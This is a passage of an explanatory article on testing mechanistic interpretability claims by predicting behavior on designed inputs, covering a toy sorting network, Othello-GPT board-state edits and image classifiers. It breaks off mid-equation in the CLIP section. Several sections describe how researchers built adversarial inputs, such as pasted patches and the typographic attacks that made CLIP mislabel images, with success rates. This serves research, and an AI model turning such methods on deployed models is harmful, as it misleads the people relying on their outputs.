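# Using mechanistic understanding to design new inputs with predicted behavior

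## What it means to predict behavior from a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a trained network, propose an account of the computation, and then test it. One test is to construct an input the network has never received and use the account to predict what the network will do with it. If the prediction is wrong, the account is mistaken or incomplete. A correct prediction can be strong or very weak evidence for the account, depending on how the researchers arrived at the input.

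### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. These results are the network's activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. A mechanism is the computation inside a network that turns a kind of input into an output.

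A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of fur in a photograph. Sometimes a single neuron tracks a single property, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for a direction in the activations, or a weighted combination of many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that changing the feature's activation must also change the behavior connected with that property.

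Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of activations for each token. An attention head is a transformer component that copies information from some positions in the text to others. For each position, it assigns a proportion to that position and each earlier one, then copies information from them in those proportions.

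A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example from a small two-layer transformer, which continues the sequence A B C A B with C. An attention head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position forward, so the position of C also stores the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches B to that stored information and copies C into the prediction.

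Researchers test such accounts mainly by ablation and patching. Ablation removes or neutralizes a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Either way, the researcher picks a score M, such as the model's margin in favor of the right answer, and compares two runs:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replaced activation)

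A circuit is necessary for a behavior if ablating it degrades the behavior, and sufficient if it reproduces the behavior when the rest of the network is neutralized. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, or any other explanation, matches the full network. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits usually explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behavior, which leaves a good deal of computation outside the circuit that could matter on a new input.

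### Edits, designed inputs and discoveries

Researchers can use an account of a mechanism to make three kinds of prediction. They can predict the effect of an internal edit, which changes activations or weights but not the input. They can predict the response to a designed input, which is an ordinary text, image or puzzle constructed because the account implies a particular response to it. Or they can start from a behavior, such as a misclassification, and use the account to find a previously unknown input that causes it.

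To predict the effect of editing a component, a researcher only needs to know what the rest of the network does with that component's output. To predict the response to a designed input, the researcher must also know what activation the input will produce in that component and what every other part of the network will do with the same input. In discovery, the researcher starts from an output and searches an enormous space of possible inputs for one that would produce it. If the search finds nothing, it can be hard to tell whether no such input exists or the search was poor.

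*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers often predict how a model will respond to interventions on its internals, but rarely predict its outputs on unseen inputs.

### A toy example

Suppose a neural network is trained to classify whether a list of four different whole numbers is in ascending order. Every training list is either ascending, like 1, 3, 5, 9, or descending, like 9, 5, 3, 1. The network could get a perfect score by checking that the last number is larger than the first, or by checking that each number is larger than the one before it. The two rules agree on every ascending or descending list, so no behavioral test on such lists, however large, can show which rule the network follows.

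The weights can. Call the items a, b, c and d. The endpoint network computes a single number, d − a, and outputs "upward" if the number is positive. Its weights on the four items are −1, 0, 0 and 1. The neighbor network has three internal neurons, which compute

max(0, a − b), max(0, b − c), max(0, c − d)

Each neuron is zero when its pair rises and otherwise equals the size of the fall. The network adds up these values and outputs "upward" only if the total is below one half.

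The list 1, 5, 3, 9 is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, whereas the sorted lists are in-distribution. The endpoint network computes 9 − 1 = 8 and wrongly outputs "upward." The neighbor network's neurons take the values 0, 2 and 0, which sum to 2, so it outputs "not upward." Anyone who has read the weights can work out both outputs before running either network.

Real networks are much harder to read than this, but the same ambiguity occurs in them. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using training data on which a counting rule and a nesting rule give identical answers. All of the models did almost perfectly on familiar strings, but they differed from one another on strings where the rules conflict.

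Examining a model's activations does not remove the ambiguity if the researcher examines them only on the training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates on every sentence about a male doctor, and causes the masculine translation, could be tracking the profession or the gender. The system is biased if the neuron tracks the profession, but may not be if it tracks the gender. Both interpretations fit all the training sentences, and only a new kind of sentence, such as one about a man with another job, can distinguish them.

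### Why a successful edit is not enough

The neighbor network also shows how an edit can mislead. Suppose a researcher ablates its middle neuron, which compares b with c, and tests the result on sorted lists. Upward lists still give a total of zero. Downward lists still have falls at the other two pairs. For 9, 5, 3, 1, the total drops from 8 to 6, which is still far above the threshold. No answer changes, so the researcher might well conclude that the neuron does nothing. But in 1, 5, 3, 9, only the middle pair falls. Without the neuron, the total is zero and the answer flips to "upward."

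Li and colleagues measured something close to this in their parentheses models. They erased the patterns that attention heads had learned by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed substantially. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.24 across models, so in these models an ablation result on familiar data was a poor guide to the component's role on new data. They conjecture that a network contains redundant circuits that compensate for the ablated one on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere.

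Components can also behave differently on new inputs. Li and colleagues identified a type of attention head that, based on its pattern on familiar strings, should have attended to one set of positions on the new strings. A quarter of these heads consistently favored the opposite set. An accurate description of such a head on familiar strings, even with correct predictions for edits on those strings, would have led to the wrong forecast for the new ones.

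Editing activations also differs from changing the input. An edit can set an activation to a value that no actual input would produce, or set it without the other activations that normally accompany it. The network's response may then be predictable but never occur in ordinary use.

### The case for judging interpretations by prediction

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and complained that researchers kept mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. They consider an evaluation weakest when it rests on intuition, as when someone generates an image that strongly excites a neuron, looks at it, and declares that the neuron detects dogs. They think it is better to predict that the neuron will respond more reliably to pictures with dogs than to pictures without them, and then to check. They consider it best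 to do something useful with the interpretation, such as constructing an adversarial example (an input made to cause an error), editing the network to a planned effect, or finding a deliberately implanted flaw. They also hold that an interpretation is valid only for the kind of data it has been tested on. By that standard, a designed input outside the familiar range tests an extrapolation, and one success does not show that the interpretation holds for every other unfamiliar input.

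Researchers who study explanations meant for users had already tried similar tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) had participants predict a model's behavior on edited inputs. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited the inputs themselves and had three minutes to flip the model's prediction. They saw the new output after every change, so they could succeed by trial and error even if the explanation didn't help. Measuring whether an explanation helped therefore requires comparing groups that received different explanations.

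Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They use "prediction" in its scientific sense, a testable expectation about what should happen under stated conditions, rather than the machine-learning sense of a model's output. They rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. They give a "maybe" on predictiveness to sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of candidate features, and to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. Attention patterns fail this standard, as do concept bottleneck models, which route their computation through concepts people chose in advance.

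In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask for more than prediction. They would judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, measured against simpler tools such as prompting or further training. On AxBench, a benchmark they cite, those tools often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. They also discuss an objection from the researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues do not dispute this, and say only that the field should track what its findings enable.

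Bau's objection is weaker against prediction than against usefulness. A correct forecast for 1, 5, 3, 9 has no practical value, but it is still evidence about the network. The harder problem is that a forecast can succeed for the wrong reasons, by luck, or by relying on a pattern that accompanies the behavior without causing it. Researchers dispute whether that last case counts as understanding.

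### Four questions to ask of a prediction

Four questions help in judging a successful prediction. Did the researchers know the mechanism before they made the input? How specific was the prediction? Did they test control inputs? Could black-box search, which uses only the network's outputs, have found the same input?

The timing of a prediction matters because it is easy to fit a mechanism to a known result. Someone who sees a network call 1, 5, 3, 9 "upward" could propose that it compares the endpoints. But it might instead compare the first two items, count whether most neighboring pairs rise, or check whether the second half adds up to more than the first. All four rules give "upward" here and are correct on every sorted list. A researcher who has settled on the endpoint rule can then test it on 5, 3, 1, 6, where it is the only one of the four that gives "upward." Selecting results afterward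 also weakens the evidence. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples and unreported failures among the field's standing problems, and ten striking inputs are less convincing if the researchers discarded ninety others.

A vague prediction is unlikely to be wrong. "The network will make mistakes on unsorted lists" will almost certainly come true, and a guess about a single yes-or-no answer is right half the time. The endpoint network gives the middle items zero weight, so we can make the much riskier prediction that its score for 1, 5, 3, 9 will be exactly 8, the same as for 1, 3, 5, 9. Similarly, naming which wrong label an image classifier will choose is a strong prediction when there are a thousand labels.

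Control inputs guard against a success that has nothing to do with the proposed mechanism. For example, the network might output "upward" for any unfamiliar input. The list 9, 3, 5, 1 is also unsorted, but its last item is smaller than its first, so the endpoint rule gives "not upward." If the network outputs "upward" for this list too, the earlier success was an accident. Tests of how well people predict a model's behavior also need controls. *Evaluating Explainable AI* balanced its data between the model's right and wrong answers so that participants could not score well just by giving the true label. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people predict held-out behavior correctly with an explanation than without one.

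Black-box search is the simplest alternative to mechanistic knowledge, and it works very well in the toy example. Four different numbers have 24 possible orders. The endpoint network answers "upward" for the 12 in which the last number exceeds the first, but only one of those answers is right, so it errs on 11 of the 24. Trying four orders at random would reveal at least one error about 91 percent of the time. Reading the weights explains the errors and identifies all 11 without any trials, but it isn't necessary for discovering that the network is faulty. Reading the weights becomes more useful as the bad inputs become rarer. If a network misbehaved on one list in a billion, random trials would almost certainly miss it, but a researcher who could read the condition for failure from the weights would not have to search.

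## Edited board states in a network trained on Othello

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It learned only from lists of moves, but researchers can read the state of the board from its activations. They can also edit those activations to represent a different board, work out which moves would be legal on it, and check whether the network predicts them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments of this kind. The experiments change the network's activations rather than its input, the list of moves. Some edits produced boards that cannot occur in any game, which makes them a demanding test of the layers that turn a board into moves.

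### The game and the network

Othello uses an 8 by 8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each color in the center, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another disc of the player's color. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and all the enclosed discs flip to the player's color. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, and the same disc can flip many times during a game. A player with no legal move passes.

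Othello-GPT has eight layers, with 512 activations for each move, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the center. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or tell it which squares are neighbors. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. A second version, trained on about 140,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5 percent of the time. Most later work uses the version trained on random games.

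To check whether the network had memorized its training games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network can handle unfamiliar lists of moves. However, the test required no knowledge of the mechanism and doesn't show how the network handles them.

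### Reading the board from activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to look for a board inside the network. Each probe takes the activations at the latest move and classifies one of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares. Probes with one extra layer of neurons did far better, and the best were wrong on 1.7 percent.

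A powerful probe might calculate the board itself from traces of the moves, in which case its success would be weak evidence that the network computes the board. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a network with random weights, where they were wrong on about 26 percent of squares. Evidently the trained network, rather than the probe, did most of the calculation. But the network might compute a board without using it, and testing that requires editing the board state inside the network.

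### Changing one disc

The edit starts with an ordinary unfinished game. The researchers run it through the first four layers, choose a square and pick its new color. They then adjust the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe reads the new color:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. The update uses gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, but changes the activations instead of the weights.

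The next layer may undo the edit, because its attention heads also read the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original game. In one example, an edit to a disc on C4 had disappeared one layer later. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the edit after every remaining layer, and eventually the network stops restoring the old disc. The choice of starting layer matters because the earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and starting too late leaves the network too little computation to turn the new board into moves.

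Finally, the researchers compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there are N legal moves, they take the network's N most probable moves and count the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it.

This example was worked out by hand from the rules. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so C5 is directly above D5. Black opens with C5, which encloses and flips the white disc on D5, leaving White with one disc, on E4. The edit turns D5 back to white.

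| | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | black |
| **D** | black | black, edited to white |
| **E** | white | black |

Before the edit, White has three legal moves. C4 encloses D4, C6 encloses D5, and E6 encloses E5. After the edit, C6 is illegal because it no longer encloses anything, but the new white disc on D5 makes three other moves legal: B5 encloses C5, D3 encloses D4, and F5 encloses E5. If the network computes moves from the edited board, its top five predictions should be exactly B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the edit doesn't affect its predictions, C6 will still be among the top five and at least one of the new moves will be missing, giving between 2 and 6 errors.

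This edited board is also unreachable, because every first move leaves four black discs and one white, and this board has three black and two white.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases with reachable boards and 1,000 with unreachable ones. As a baseline, they compared the network's unedited predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. The list of predicted moves is as long as the list of legal moves, so each wrong prediction means that a legal move is missing, and a case with any mistake has at least two errors. The averages therefore imply that at least about 94 percent of the reachable cases and 97 percent of the unreachable ones had no errors.

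### "Mine" and "yours"

The extra layer in the successful probes suggested that the network stores the board in a complicated, nonlinear form. Nanda (2023), in *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*, doubted this, and was wary of gradient descent, which is powerful enough to push activations far from their normal values. While examining individual neurons, Nanda noticed one that tracked whose discs were on two squares rather than the discs' color. It responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colors when White was to move.

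This explains why the linear probes failed. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If we write black as +1 and white as −1, then

color = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. If the network stores m along some direction, that direction corresponds to "black" on one move and "white" on the next, so a linear probe for color finds no consistent pattern. A probe with an extra layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspected that the earlier probes had done this.

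Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, yours or empty. The probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75 percent for linear probes trained to distinguish black from white. According to Nanda's post, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probes were computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

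The discovery made the edit much simpler. To flip a disc from yours to mine, the researcher adds a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square at every layer:

x′ = x + α · d

This method needs no gradient descent. In 1,000 tests, Nanda and colleagues averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 for the baseline. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Every move in Othello adds a disc and none removes one, so a board with an erased disc has one too few for the number of moves played.

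Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked whether the network holds a second linear copy of the board that these edits miss. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after a late layer and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33 percent, no better than guessing among three options, compared with 99.4 percent before the removal.

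Edits can still spill over to other squares. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) flipped the disc on A1, which should not have changed the legal moves. The edit also flipped B2 in the network's copy of the board, because the directions for the two squares overlap, and the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The prediction based on the intended board failed, but the network's moves were consistent with the board decoded with probes after the edit. Predicting an edit's effect therefore requires checking all 64 squares, not only the intended one.

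Baldwin also replaced the whole board at once by calculating a full set of activations from the board of a different game and overwriting the network's own activations with them. In about 28,000 tests, this method worked best in layers 4 and 5, although the probes decoded the board most accurately in layer 6.

### What the unreachable boards show

Othello-GPT predicted legal moves for unreachable boards at least as well as for reachable ones. A memorized table of boards and their legal moves would have no entry for an unreachable board, so the network's later layers must calculate moves from the contents of the squares, in a way that extends to combinations that were not in the training data.

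How new these boards are to the network depends on how it processes them. The board in the example above is impossible, but the line that makes B5 legal (an empty square, an opposing disc and a disc of one's own) occurs in huge numbers of real games. If the network checks each line separately, an unreachable board is a new arrangement of familiar lines.

The unreachable boards are new internal states, not new inputs. In every test, the network received an ordinary game, and the edit then changed its internal board to one that no legal list of moves could produce. The edits don't indicate what the network would do with an illegal list, to which the rules assign no board. They also don't test the first half of the computation, which turns moves into a board, because the edit overwrites its result.

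The predictions were strong because they specified a complete list of moves in advance, and the baseline shows that the unedited network would have failed. But Li and colleagues derived the lists from the rules of Othello. They knew what the activations stood for but didn't know how the later layers find legal moves.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a paper on when AI systems deserve credit for understanding, discusses the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that the Othello work shows language models building "world models." The paper accepts that the edits reveal a learned representation of the board with a demonstrated role in prediction. It argues that calling this a world model does not by itself justify broader claims about understanding.

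### Does a readable board imply a uniform rule?

There are several reasons to doubt that the network applies one rule for legal moves to every square, as a programmer's code would, even though the success of the edits might suggest it.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for neurons that detect the lines that make a move legal. A1, for example, has three lines leading away from it, and each can enclose between one and six discs, so 18 patterns make A1 legal. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns, including those for the four center squares, where nobody ever plays. In three of the later layers, neurons devoted to a single move detected 75 percent of the patterns almost perfectly. Ablating neurons of this type typically lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percent and barely changed the probabilities of other moves.

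The network seems to build the board from similar local rules, some of which are only usually right. One rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's, sometimes wrongly, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal predictions may come from positions its rules handle badly. That idea could be used to design a proper input, a legal game in which many rules fail at once, but they left the study of these errors to future work.

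A commenter on their post questioned the contrast between rules of thumb and an algorithm. If a computer ran an ordinary program for finding legal moves, with its steps in parallel, an observer would also see many small local checks. The important question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of checks. A transformer with eight layers can't replay a 60-move game one step at a time, so it may have to work in parallel.

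In November 2025, Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They trained a decision tree for each neuron, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how strongly the neuron would activate. The trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting from 0). The other neurons may follow longer rules, or none that a person could easily state.

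Singh and colleagues then tested whether the rules could predict the effect of an ablation. For each playable square, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one straight. They ablated the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern, and compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. As the rules predicted, the move's probability fell more in the first group, by an average of 0.057 compared with 0.031 in the second. It dropped below 1 percent of its original value in 5.8 percent of positions in the first group and 1.5 percent in the second. With the 12 squares around the center excluded, those figures were 7.7 and 0.76 percent. In most positions, though, the probability stayed well above that threshold, and the researchers conclude that the network has other ways of predicting the move.

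Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of this in late positions. From about move 30 onward, the network often has the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves. Edits to the board still worked in late games, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use a shortcut first and the board later, in which case a correct prediction about an edit would not reveal the shortcut.

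Comparing more networks does not settle the matter either. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (March 2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time, but the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map to align the final activations of one model with those of another. On random games, the similarity after alignment ranged from 73 to 97 percent, and they regard this as much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

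That conclusion is debatable. Yuan and Søgaard compared models trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games these models predicted illegal moves 24 to 38 percent of the time. Networks that break the rules this often can evidently still have similar activations. The study also included no edits, so it shows that the models have similar activations but not that they use them in the same way.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found that a network can use the same representation of the board for games with different rules. They trained networks on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Using a probe trained on one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other worked almost as well as using the matching probe.

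A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 determined which game's moves the network favored. On ambiguous lists, the network gave standard Othello 48 percent of the probability it placed on moves legal in only one game. Pushing the circuit's activations in one direction raised this share to 68 percent, and pushing them in the other lowered it to 1 percent. A simpler edit at layer 5 shifted predictions toward the variant but barely changed how well probes could read the variant's board. Knowing only the board representation would not have been enough to predict which moves would follow.

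The circuit is also easy to overlook. When Chawla and colleagues ablated it, the total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. As with the parentheses models, an ablation that has little effect on average can have a large effect on a few inputs.

A second variant, which removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them, gave a different result. Very few of its games are also legal in standard Othello beyond about move 12, so the network was trained on almost no move lists of that length that were legal in both games and labeled by the variant's rules. On these lists, probes that read the variant's board accurately in ordinary games were right on only 67 percent of squares, while probes for the standard board were right on 99 percent. Here the inputs themselves were out-of-distribution,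 and the network no longer reliably represented the variant's board.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello also rely on the board when they learn a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small sample, and tested them on other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave no advantage.

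When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board itself, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it produced frequently matched those on the real board. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. Their explanation is that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves. This is compatible with the successful edits, which were tested only on legal moves. But it means an edit that correctly changes the predicted moves is poor evidence for how the network would perform on any other task involving the board, such as determining which player has more discs.

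## Misclassified images assembled from known visual features

The Othello experiments changed a network's activations but not its input. Researchers who study image classifiers have instead changed the input. They work out which visual features push a network toward a class, add those features to a picture of something else, and predict that the network will choose the wrong label. Most adversarial images come from an algorithm that adjusts pixels until the network errs, but a person designs these based on an idea of which features the network responds to. The change is usually obvious, such as a baseball pasted next to a whale.

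### Patches from an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand classes. They ran a million training images through it and recorded the activations at one random position in each image. An algorithm arranged these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a small picture that would produce roughly that average. The atlas shows animal ears, plants, buildings, water and many other things the network represents.

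They also estimated how strongly each cell supports each class:

attribution to class c = h · ∂(score for c)/∂h

Here h is the list of activations, and the derivative measures how quickly the network's score for class c rises as each activation increases. To compare two similar classes, the researchers plotted each cell by the difference between its attributions to the two classes.

In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark," one cell on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to be using one detector for both stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark." When they enlarged the ball, the label changed to "baseball." In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver," a shiny metallic cell on the diver side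 also supported "steam locomotive," apparently because the network detects air tanks with the same feature. A third patch, noodles added to a frying pan to produce "wok," was less effective. This could be expected from the atlas, because the noodle cells lay nearer the middle of the plot.

In a larger test, the researchers tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The classification changed to the intended class for about two in five images. The rate rose to about one in two when they used the best corner and size for each image, but choosing these involved a small black-box search. As a control, they pasted in patches of random noise to check that the real patches weren't succeeding merely by covering part of the animal.

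Each prediction was for one specific wrong label out of a thousand, but the predictions were far from reliable. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that optimized adversarial patches work much better, that many pairs of classes yield no useful patch, and that they tested only one network. They think a more systematic search would probably find more patches, but they found these in the atlas before they knew to look for any.

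### Logical descriptions of single neurons

An atlas cell shows the combined activity of many neurons, averaged over many images, and a person has to interpret the picture. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the interpretation for individual neurons. They used a network trained to recognize scenes, and a set of images in which people had marked every region showing water, a staircase, the color blue and about 1,100 other concepts. For each of the 512 neurons in the network's last convolutional layer, a program searched for the combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched the places where the neuron was most active. It scored each formula by its overlap with the neuron:

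overlap = (places where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (places where at least one of these holds)

The longer formulas corrected some misleading labels. An earlier method had labeled one neuron "bullring." The neuron's formula also included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so anyone relying on the original label would have wrongly predicted its response to most sports photographs. The average overlap rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. This is still low, so much of the neurons' behavior remains unexplained. In a random sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

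Mu and Andreas used neurons like these to find ways to fool the network. This layer feeds directly into the output, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron supports that class. One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room." Another neuron supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that is not blue. When they colored the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto."

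Mu and Andreas tried the same pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes. Many of them also misclassified the blue water picture, but only the original network misclassified the igloo picture. They take the first result as a sign of bias in the training data. If so, someone might have predicted it by studying the data alone. The igloo result is better evidence for the value of reading neurons because it depends on a quirk of one network.

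The researchers also applied the method to text, using a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One neuron responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction." The first sentence of one test pair described three women preparing a meal, and the researchers changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." The correct answer became "neither," but the network answered "contradiction." Predicting this error did not require examining the neuron, because other researchers had already shown, by counting words in the training data, that "nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions.

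Mu and Andreas chose their examples by hand and gave no overall success rate, but they varied the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was very small, while a patch meant to turn "street" into "fire escape" was less reliable.

### Written labels

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images from the internet and their captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each output a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when an image and a caption belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image's numbers with those for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose numbers are most similar.

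Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject in many forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider," and Spider-Man in costume or in drawings. If a neuron like this contributes to a class, writing the matching word on an unrelated object should cause a misclassification. OpenAI's shorter account, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$." Adding that string to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

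Goh and colleagues first put handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the classification. They called this a typographic attack. To measure it, they printed a piece of text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, covering 7 or 8 percent of the pixels, and counted how often the top label changed to the intended class, excluding images that already had that label. For a photograph of a chihuahua, the top label was "Chihuahua," with a probability of 17.5 percent. With "pizza" printed across the photograph, "pizza" received 83.7 percent.

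They found the attack texts in two ways. They first looked for neurons sensitive to text, which led them to "trash," "meow" and "$$$." Adding "trash" caused 95.4 percent of the images to be classified as waste containers, while "meow" caused 46.5 percent to be classified as Siamese cats and "$$$" caused 36.4 percent to be classified as piggy banks. They also tried the names of the ImageNet classes by brute force and kept the short ones that worked. This black-box search found "pizza," "iPod," "rifle" and "shark." The "shark" attack succeeded on 62.2 percent of images.

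The neurons were therefore not the only route to a successful attack, and they were probably not the origin of the idea. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and proposed typographic attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The neurons did supply strings that a search restricted to class names could not have found.

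### The second-order effect of a neuron

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated the same idea. They used versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch and another for an extra position called the class token. Only the class token's final activations become the encoder's output, so information in the patches has to pass through attention heads to the class token to affect the output.

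This makes it difficult to tell what a neuron does. Its direct effect on the output, through the class token alone, is close to constant. Ablating it doesn't reveal much either, because other neurons compensate, as the redundant circuits in the parentheses models seemed to do. Gandelsman and colleagues instead measured what a neuron contributes through the attention heads in later layers. They call this the second-order effect:

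φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aᵢₕ(I) · (P Wₕ w)

The sum runs over every position i in the image I and every later attention head h. The neuron's activation at position i is pᵢ, and aᵢₕ is the proportion of head h's attention that goes to that position when the head updates the class token. When the neuron is active, it adds the vector w to the activations. Wₕ describes how head h transforms what it copies, and P converts the result into the output space that images and text share. Only p and a depend on the image, while the final bracket depends only on the weights.

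In a 12-layer CLIP model, the effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10. Replacing all the second-order effects of layer 9 with their averages reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6 percent, whereas ablating the neurons in the usual way left it at 52.3 percent. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images. And when it did have an effect, it pushed the output along roughly the same line every time, so the researchers could approximate the effect by a single direction r, multiplied by an amount x that depends on the image, plus a constant b:

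φ(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b

When they substituted this approximation for every neuron in a layer, accuracy barely changed.

### From a neuron to a picture

Since r lies in the space that CLIP also uses for text, words can describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues took the 30,000 most common English words, ran them through the text encoder, and used an algorithm to find a small set of words whose weighted sum comes close to r:

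r ≈ γ₁t₁ + γ₂t₂ + …

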